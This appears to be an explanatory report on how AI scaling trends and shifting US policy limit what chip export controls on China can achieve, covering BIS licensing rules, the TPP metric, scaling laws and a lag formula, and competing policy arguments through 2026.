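# How AI scaling trends and changes in US policy limit what chip export controls can achieve

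## What chip export controls cover and how they are meant to work

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and of the machines and memory used to make them, mainly to slow China's progress in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions, which began in October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened them since. AI systems need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, and only a few companies can make the chips that supply it. A government with authority over those companies can therefore hope to limit what AI developers in another country can build and run.

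What the controls can achieve depends on how much compute AI progress requires and on whether the US government keeps the rules in place. The compute required changes as developers improve their methods and find new uses for their models. The rules may not last, because the agency that imposes a restriction can also lift it.

### AI chips and the companies that make them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images for games, which requires repeating the same small calculation for many points at once. AI models need similar arithmetic. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. A GPU spreads that arithmetic over thousands of small units working in parallel. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, added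 special units for multiplying grids. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), each unit in the first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock.

The numbers also have to reach the arithmetic units from memory, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits beside the processor. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of Nvidia's data center chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

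Developers use these chips mainly for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusts its parameters until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, so inference costs grow with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Researchers also use compute for experiments, testing many ideas at small scale before they commit to a large training run.

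Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them using processes tailored to them. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Software also limits competition. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best 2025 chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, but they still expected no large shift in the market, in large part because programmers rely on Nvidia's CUDA software.

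This concentration is what makes the controls powerful, but several of the crucial companies are outside the United States. CSIS argues that the controls' success depends on whether the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany are willing to apply similar ones.

### What needs a license

BIS controls the chips themselves, the tools for making them, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The tools it added in October 2023 are, with few exceptions, used only to make processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or finer, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS added memory in December 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues read the rule as generally still allowing exporters to ship the older HBM2 standard without a license, but requiring one for HBM2e and everything newer. If memory is already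 packaged with a processor, BIS assesses the whole chip instead of the memory separately.

Three other powers extend the controls beyond these lists. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions, including Huawei, that exporters need a license to supply. Finally, it controls services as well as goods, so American citizens and firms need a license to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips, wherever the equipment comes from.

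A license is the government's permission for a particular export. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application under a policy it announces in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses most applications, while under "case-by-case review" it decides each on its merits. The government can therefore loosen a control without taking any chips off the list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this by moving Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China.

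The buyer's ownership matters as well as its location. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, under the 2023 rules BIS would probably refuse a license for Nvidia's H100 chip to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese company, but would probably grant one to a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company.

### How BIS rates a chip

To decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023, defines it as follows:

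TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second. The formula doubles this number because chipmakers count each step as two operations, and the result normally equals the speed on the maker's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length offsets that gain. In BIS's example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and another that does 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The score excludes extra speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

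Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export, does about 148 trillion, so its TPP is about 2,370. The H100's TPP is therefore about 6.7 times the H20's. Independent calculations by Del Sozzo and colleagues give the same ratio. They put the TPP of Nvidia's strongest chip, the B300, at 23.6 times that of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. Dividing 23.6 by 3.54 also gives about 6.7.

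BIS worried that buyers would get around the TPP limit by using larger numbers of smaller chips, so it added a second measure, performance density. This is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the silicon that does the processing. The 2023 rule combined the two measures for data center chips bound for China.

| TPP and performance density | Treatment in the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|
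| TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| Any other combination | No license needed for the chip as such |

The H100 falls in the top row. The H20's TPP of 2,370 is just under the 2,400 line, but because it is above 1,600, the chip's density must also be below 3.2. That requires more than about 740 square millimeters of processing silicon, so a chip with this TPP must be very large and run well below the usual speed for its size.

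Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the chip limits don't account for memory size or speed, which matter especially for inference, and that the H20 is stronger at inference than its TPP suggests.

BIS has since begun using TPP to measure whole data centers as well. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license for chips bound for any data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That equals about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

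### What the government says the controls are for

In the 2023 rule, BIS said it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It listed uses such as unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyberattacks. Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, stated a broader aim in a December 2023 speech quoted by CSIS: "No way are we going to let them catch up." According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, another law firm's summary, the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and also to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

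The emphasis shifted again in 2026. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened the way for H200 sales in January, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau set out to stop companies from China and similar countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centers. It exempted systems that recommend products or videos because it saw no comparable security threat in them. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead in the AI race. Strengthening American technology, reducing security threats and protecting the lead in AI are overlapping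 aims, but a policy can serve one of them and do little for another.

### From a refused license to a strategic effect

All of these aims rest on the same chain of causes:

chips denied → less compute held → less training, experiment and inference → weaker or scarcer AI → strategic effect

Refusing a license reduces China's compute only if the buyer finds no substitute. Chinese companies can use chips stockpiled before a rule took effect. CSIS cites reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips it had stockpiled before October 2022. Chinese companies can also buy domestic chips, obtain controlled chips through diversion (the movement of chips to a buyer or country that the rules exclude), or rent chips in another company's data center abroad, known as remote access. Or they can buy more of the weaker chips that the rules allow. This last option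 costs more for the same compute; Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s. For a developer who can link many chips together, this 5.16-fold gap describes the handicap better than the 23.6-fold gap between single chips, though using more chips also takes more electricity and engineering.

A developer with less compute has to train a smaller model, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. Cutting experiments may set it back the most over time, because researchers use experiments to find better methods.

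AI scaling trends affect the middle of the chain. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall predictably as its developer adds compute, data and parameters, and they call these relationships scaling laws. Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, or how capable a model a developer can build with a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency rises fourfold, a Chinese developer with a quarter of the chips an American rival had in the base year can match what the rival did then. The rival has probably improved too, so the Chinese developer may still be as far behind as before. Whether the controls have failed depends on whether they are meant to keep China below a certain level of capability or behind the United States.

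Policy acts at the start of the chain, by setting which chips a buyer may have and on what terms, and it can outweigh several years of technical change. While BIS holds a TPP limit fixed and Nvidia's chips keep improving, the gap between the best chip and the best exportable chip widens. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that allowing the H200 shrinks this gap from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At a doubling time of 1.43 years, that change equals roughly four years of progress in Nvidia's chips. The gap in TPP per dollar also falls, from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. These figures are upper bounds on the disadvantage, because the calculation assumes that the controls work and that no company beyond their reach sells a comparable chip.

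Enforcement also belongs at the start of the chain, and for now it consists largely of paperwork. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such checks depend on honest answers. Technical security measures would supplement them. These are features of a chip, its firmware or its software that help verify or enforce an export rule. Location verification, for example, checks whether a chip is where its exporter said it would be. These measures could make forbidden chips harder to obtain, but they would not change how much compute a model needs, and they cannot block chips that the US government has decided to let companies sell.

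### Four meanings of "effective"

People who disagree about whether the controls are effective often have different results in mind. Many mean that Chinese developers reach a given ability months or years later than they would have without the controls. The measurable lag between American and Chinese developers is only indirect evidence of this delay, since Chinese developers might have trailed anyway. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last, and recall that Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. Their doubt is a strong objection to a plan to stay ahead permanently, but a weaker one if the aim is to gain a few years. The comparison is also imperfect because advanced chipmaking, unlike textile production at the time, depends on a machine that only one company in the world can build.

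Others mean that Chinese companies would deploy less AI. A Chinese company might build a model as good as an American one but lack the chips to serve as many customers or keep as many copies working on long tasks. Benchmark scores would not show this difference, so the evidence would have to come from chip counts and usage records.

A third goal is to weaken China's chip industry, which the controls on tools and memory serve most directly. This goal can conflict with the first two, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia cannot sell in China. Del Sozzo and colleagues also expect restrictions to strengthen the incentive to develop alternatives. An official who most wants to weaken the chip industry may therefore want to sell China good American chips but withhold the tools to make similar ones, while an official who most wants to delay China's development of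 dangerous AI capabilities will want to withhold both.

The last meaning is less military use, which is the purpose BIS gave in 2023 and the hardest to observe from outside. An army running a few models needs far fewer chips than a company serving the public, so it might be well supplied even during a severe national shortage. When CSET reviewed the 2023 rules, it expected them to make Chinese companies rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, but called the effect on China's weapons programs and military modernization an open question.

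## Theory: what a shortage of chips costs when AI follows scaling laws

How far a chip shortage sets a developer back depends on how much more capable each extra unit of compute makes its models. Researchers measured the scaling laws for language models in the early 2020s, and American officials had those results in mind when they designed the chip controls.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

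A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changed with the size of the model, the amount of training text and the compute. It fell along a power law in each case. For compute, the law is:

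L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from their measurements. Later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

The constant L∞ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because writers have choices and no model could predict every word. More compute can reduce only the excess loss, the part above L∞.

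*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that the exponent α is small in many experiments with language models, so returns diminish steeply. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the excess loss would take about a million times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* also cautions that the law is a local description of experiments and not a theorem, so the slope may change outside the measured range.

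A developer can spend compute on a larger model or on more text. Kaplan and colleagues leaned too far towards larger models because they extrapolated from the early stages of training, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters. They described the loss with this formula:

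L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor again, the second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text. Training takes C ≈ 6ND operations, an approximation that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) also uses. With C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, and the best choice balances the two errors. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

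"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its result by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the same budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and cost less to run because it was smaller. Anyone who read the paper could copy this gain in algorithmic efficiency.

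Both the constants and the recipe are open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and challenged the confidence intervals around the fitted numbers. The recipe's rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a developer who expects many users does better to train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. That saving is especially attractive to a developer who is short of chips.

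### From a research result to an export rule

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, described the reasoning behind the controls in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve very quickly and compute would matter more and more. Some of his colleagues were certain of this, while McGuire thought it was a strong possibility. They all expected the policy to be worthwhile whether or not the theory proved right.

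Compute was also easier to regulate, because officials can count and license chips but not ideas. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the focus on compute to Ben Buchanan, who described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute and argued that compute gave the United States the most durable advantage. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The first controls followed in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

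Gupta and Reddie think that officials drew too much from the scaling laws. The laws describe how well a general language model predicts text, and Gupta and Reddie deny that military danger rises in proportion to compute. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, on small computers about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Researchers have also described a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A shortage of data center chips would hardly affect such systems. This is a strong objection to controls meant to stop military AI in general, but a weaker one to controls meant to delay the most capable general models, which need large amounts of compute.

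### How long a rival trails

Scaling laws also make it possible to work out how many months a shortage costs. Suppose a leader's effective compute, which counts both chips and better methods, starts at E₀ and grows g-fold every year. After t years the leader has E₀ × g^t. A rival with r times less compute that grows at the same rate has E₀ × g^t / r. The rival reaches the leader's position at time t after a further τ years, when growth has made up for the factor r:

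E₀ × g^(t + τ) / r = E₀ × g^t

g^τ = r

τ = ln(r) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and g is 15, the lag is ln(10) / ln(15), or 0.85 years (about 10 months). If g is only 3, the lag is ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1 years (about 25 months).

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's (r) | Lag if g = 15 | Lag if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 8 months |
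| 5 | 7 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 25 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 33 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 50 months |

Denying a rival chips also has diminishing returns. Each halving of its compute adds the same amount to its lag, about three months when g is 15, so going from a tenfold to a hundredfold shortage only doubles the lag.

The exponent α does not appear in the formula for the lag. As long as more effective compute means more ability, the rival needs as much effective compute as the leader to match its ability, so the lag depends only on how far behind the rival's effective compute is and how fast it grows. Diminishing returns affect how much the lag matters.

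Estimates of g vary, partly because algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, or grew fourfold a year. It also cites a finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 10, so a rival with a tenth of the compute would trail by about one year. Algorithmic efficiency may have improved at a different rate for language models.

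Faster progress shortens the lag because the rival's chips and methods are improving too, so it reaches any given level of effective compute sooner. But each month of lag then represents a larger gap in effective compute. At a g of 15, effective compute grows by about 25% a month, against 10% at a g of 3. The leader's effective compute grows tenfold during the lag in both cases, over 10 months in the first and 25 months in the second, so on any given day the rival is equally far behind. An observer who counted only months would think the rival was catching up whenever progress sped up, even if its share of the world's chips had not changed.

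McGuire and his host on the CFR podcast, Sebastian Mallaby, disagreed about which of these measures matters. McGuire argued that as frontier models take ever more chips, being six months behind becomes a bigger disadvantage. Mallaby replied that a lag of three to six months means little, because companies and armies differ by more than that in how quickly they put a model to use. McGuire accepted that speed of use counts, but said it could not overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months. Mallaby's argument is stronger for ordinary business software, which takes a long time to install and learn, than for an ability that its owner can use at once, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software.

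### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that both sides know the same methods. If the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the rival's, a tenfold shortage of chips becomes a twentyfold shortage of effective compute, and the lag at a g of 15 grows from 10 to 13 months. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change companies, when someone leaks them or when another team finds them independently. Chinese researchers could also gain the advantage if a shortage pushed them to find more efficient methods that their American rivals had not looked for.

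The formula also assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model, but a rival can concentrate its chips. If the leader devotes a tenth of its compute to its largest training run and the rival devotes half, a tenfold shortage overall is only a twofold shortage for that run, and the lag at a g of 15 falls to about three months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match a leading American cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, and possibly to keep pace as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. It added that one frontier model would need millions of GPUs by 2030 if the trend continued. Concentrating chips also leaves fewer for experiments and for serving users.

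Distillation violates a third assumption. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one can skip some of the work that went into the stronger model, and so get a more capable model from the same compute. Rivals can also skip work if they obtain a stronger model's parameters, either because the leader published them or because someone stole them. These methods reduce a rival's lag behind the leader but do much less to help it overtake, because they require a stronger model to copy.

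Finally, the two sides may not grow at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the rival's 12-fold, a tenfold gap becomes a nearly twentyfold gap after three years. The rival's delay grows too. It reaches the leader's starting position after about 11 months, but it reaches the leader's year-three position more than 14 months after the leader does. McGuire had this widening in mind when he said that the controls become more punishing over time. The widening depends on the rival's chip supply continuing to grow more slowly, which in turn depends on enforcement, Chinese manufacturing and American policy.

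### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leader

Pilz and colleagues explain why AI abilities can spread even while the leader stays ahead. In their framework, an AI model's performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the developer's spending in dollars, f_h converts dollars into training operations based on the price of hardware, and f_a converts those operations into performance based on algorithmic efficiency. Both conversions improve over time.

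The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which benefits large spenders as well as small ones.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, all waiting for efficiency gains to bring a new ability within reach. The large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the other two have moved well beyond it.

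Export controls mainly affect f_h, because they raise the price of compute for Chinese buyers. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. At that ratio, a Chinese developer who could buy only H20s would trail an American rival that had the same budget but could buy B300s by about 7 months if g were 15, and by about 18 months if g were 3.

Because of the access effect, export controls can delay a country from gaining a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it unless they stop the growth of the country's effective compute altogether. If the ability takes a fixed amount of effective compute, and the country now has a tenth of it, the country will get there in ln(10)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which its effective compute grows each year. Slowing that growth from 15-fold to 10-fold a year would move the date from about 10 months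 away to 12. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from a rival therefore has to decide how to use the time it gains. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leader's better models for defense, for example to find weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where even a better model may not find a cure for something a weaker one helped to design.

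The performance effect is more encouraging for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead. Falling costs also benefit the country with more compute, so they do not erode its lead by themselves. The lead can last as long as the difference in compute does, even as each individual ability spreads.

Competitors do catch up with the leader, however, when better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Their example is software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s and leaves the leader almost nothing to gain. Even then, a country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. And where competitors fight over a fixed prize, as in high-speed trading, a very small advantage in performance can still bring a large reward.

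### What a delay is worth

A delay of ten months could be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on what happens during it. Jake Sullivan, by then out of government, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, set out the possibilities in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* they ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) or will level off for an extended period, whether it is easy or hard to copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. When China is racing, their views on export controls are:

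| Direction of AI progress | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Towards superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them | Chip controls are nearly useless if China has its own alternative; otherwise they still buy some time |
| Levels off, with uneven abilities | Controls remain valuable, but should not hinder the spread of American AI abroad | Controls bring less benefit and may sometimes do harm |

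Even a narrow lead could prove decisive if progress leads to superintelligence, because the first country to reach it might use its systems to build better ones. If progress levels off, a country gains less from reaching a new ability first, and wide use of AI and sales to other countries matter more. Sullivan helped create the controls, so he has a record to defend, but the framework does not assume that the controls are always right.

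ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary from a law and economics center, argues that the value of the controls also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls could give the United States a strategic advantage. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have learned to make its own advanced chips, and the controls will have sped up that effort while costing American companies sales. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly Chinese chipmaking can improve without foreign machines, which ICLE treats as uncertain.

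Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that any date will be decisive. It argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will copy each advance, and it notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. That example supports the claim that a lead will end, but four years is longer than all but the longest lag in the table.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

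The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. M. MacCarthy defended the decision for the Brookings Institution in February 2026, in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen ...*. He argued that strict controls made sense if superintelligence was close and only the best American chips could produce it. But he wrote that scaling seemed "to have hit a wall". In his view, new models brought modest gains on selected tests, rival language models had become hard to tell apart, and further progress would come from useful applications such as coding tools. Unless superintelligence was close, he saw little reason to shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

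Later measurements contradict the claim that progress had leveled off. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the average of 14 that Epoch reported for the period since September 2024. Scores rose more sharply on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026, a month after MacCarthy's essay. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

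A model can improve quickly on tests and still be poor at other work, so these scores do not show that superintelligence is near. They also do not separate the effect of larger training runs from the effects of better methods or more computation when a model answers. MacCarthy may therefore have been partly right that simply adding parameters and data was bringing smaller returns. But this would weaken the case for controls only if the newer sources of progress needed few chips, and developers need compute to test new methods and to run models for longer.

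The "wall" metaphor also covers two situations. If companies run out of money or electricity to expand their training runs, g falls, and the formula gives a longer lag for the same shortage of chips. If extra compute no longer produces useful abilities, developers reach a performance ceiling, and a country with fewer chips can catch up. Only the second situation supports MacCarthy's conclusion. Even then, the conclusion needs further argument, because Sullivan and Feldman think controls remain valuable without superintelligence if catching up is hard.

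MacCarthy also gave reasons that do not depend on a wall. One is that Chinese chipmakers would gain the customers that Nvidia loses. The think tank ITIF had made a similar case in May 2025, in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. It supported keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but called cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

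The commercial argument looks weaker while chips are scarce. McGuire said that every American AI company was short of compute, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China has other buyers. Chinese substitutes were also well behind. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at DeepSeek rated Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which has slower memory than the H200. Makers of chipmaking equipment had warned of a "death spiral", but ICLE cites industry research showing that the first two years of controls were very good for their business. The longer-term danger remains that a guaranteed home market could help Huawei, even if Nvidia loses nothing this year.

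MacCarthy's other reason is that the controls seemed to achieve little. DeepSeek and Alibaba had produced capable models despite them, and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, had built its GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. Asia Society makes the same point, estimating that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to two or three months. But Chinese developers could build capable models even if the controls worked. A developer with a fifth of its rival's compute would trail by only seven months if g were 15, and by less if it concentrated its chips or used distillation.

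The case for looser controls can be made without the wall, but it is narrower. It has to show that keeping Chinese customers dependent on American chips is worth more than the months of delay those chips would remove. Halving the compute gap removes about three months of delay if g is 15 and about eight if g is 3. Those months may be worth a great deal if they fall in a period of rapid improvement in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example.

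### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reached the opposite conclusion from MacCarthy's in May 2026. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and describes two outcomes. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, ends Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, tightens controls on chipmaking tools and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further ahead, and China does not match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves these routes open or loosens its rules. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. China can also export older chips to data centers around the world, because American chips meet some of its own needs.

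Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and curbs on distillation would protect Claude from imitation. Its call for the government to promote American AI abroad could bring it customers. It also buys large amounts of compute, so it may benefit when chips that Nvidia might have sold to China stay available to other buyers. In an earlier submission, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that would have limited the number of advanced chips many countries could buy. These interests are a reason to check the figures against other sources, though they don't make the argument wrong. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

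The forecast is based on a large difference in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. In the lag formula, an 11-fold difference produces a lead of 12 months when g is 11 and 24 months when g is 3.3. Anthropic's range is therefore consistent with its compute estimate if growth is moderate.

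But Anthropic also expects progress to speed up. It cites its model Mythos Preview, which it says helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and it expects AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI. If that acceleration raised g to 15, an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of 10 to 11 months. A 12-month lead would require a 15-fold advantage in effective compute, and a 24-month lead would require a 225-fold one.

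Anthropic responds that an advantage in compute is self-reinforcing. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more efficient methods, and its better models help it find still more. The two sides would then no longer use the same methods, and the gap in effective compute would become larger than the gap in chips. For a 12-month lead, American methods would have to be only about 1.4 times as efficient as Chinese ones. For a 24-month lead, they would have to be about 20 times as efficient, and American companies would have to keep them secret even as researchers change jobs and Chinese laboratories make their own discoveries.

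## Measurements of training: how fast the chips needed for a given ability fall

The lag formula depends on g, the yearly growth in effective compute, which comes partly from better methods. Researchers estimate this part by comparing models of similar ability from different years, which requires knowing each model's ability, release date and training compute. Developers often keep training compute secret, which is partly why estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

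### Three estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known figure is threefold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered the results of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of test text. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which a model's error depends on its parameters N and training tokens D, and let better methods stretch both quantities:

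N_eff = N × e^(u(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(v(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and u and v are the rates of improvement. A newer method has the same effect as a larger model and more text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so efficiency grows at the combined rate u + v. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

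This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out later training in reasoning. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI piece by a co-author of the study, acknowledges that this assumption might have made the measured growth up to nine times too fast.

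The second estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then related ability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

A developer gains k in ability each time it multiplies its compute by e (about 2.72), and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The measured values are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, in a year.

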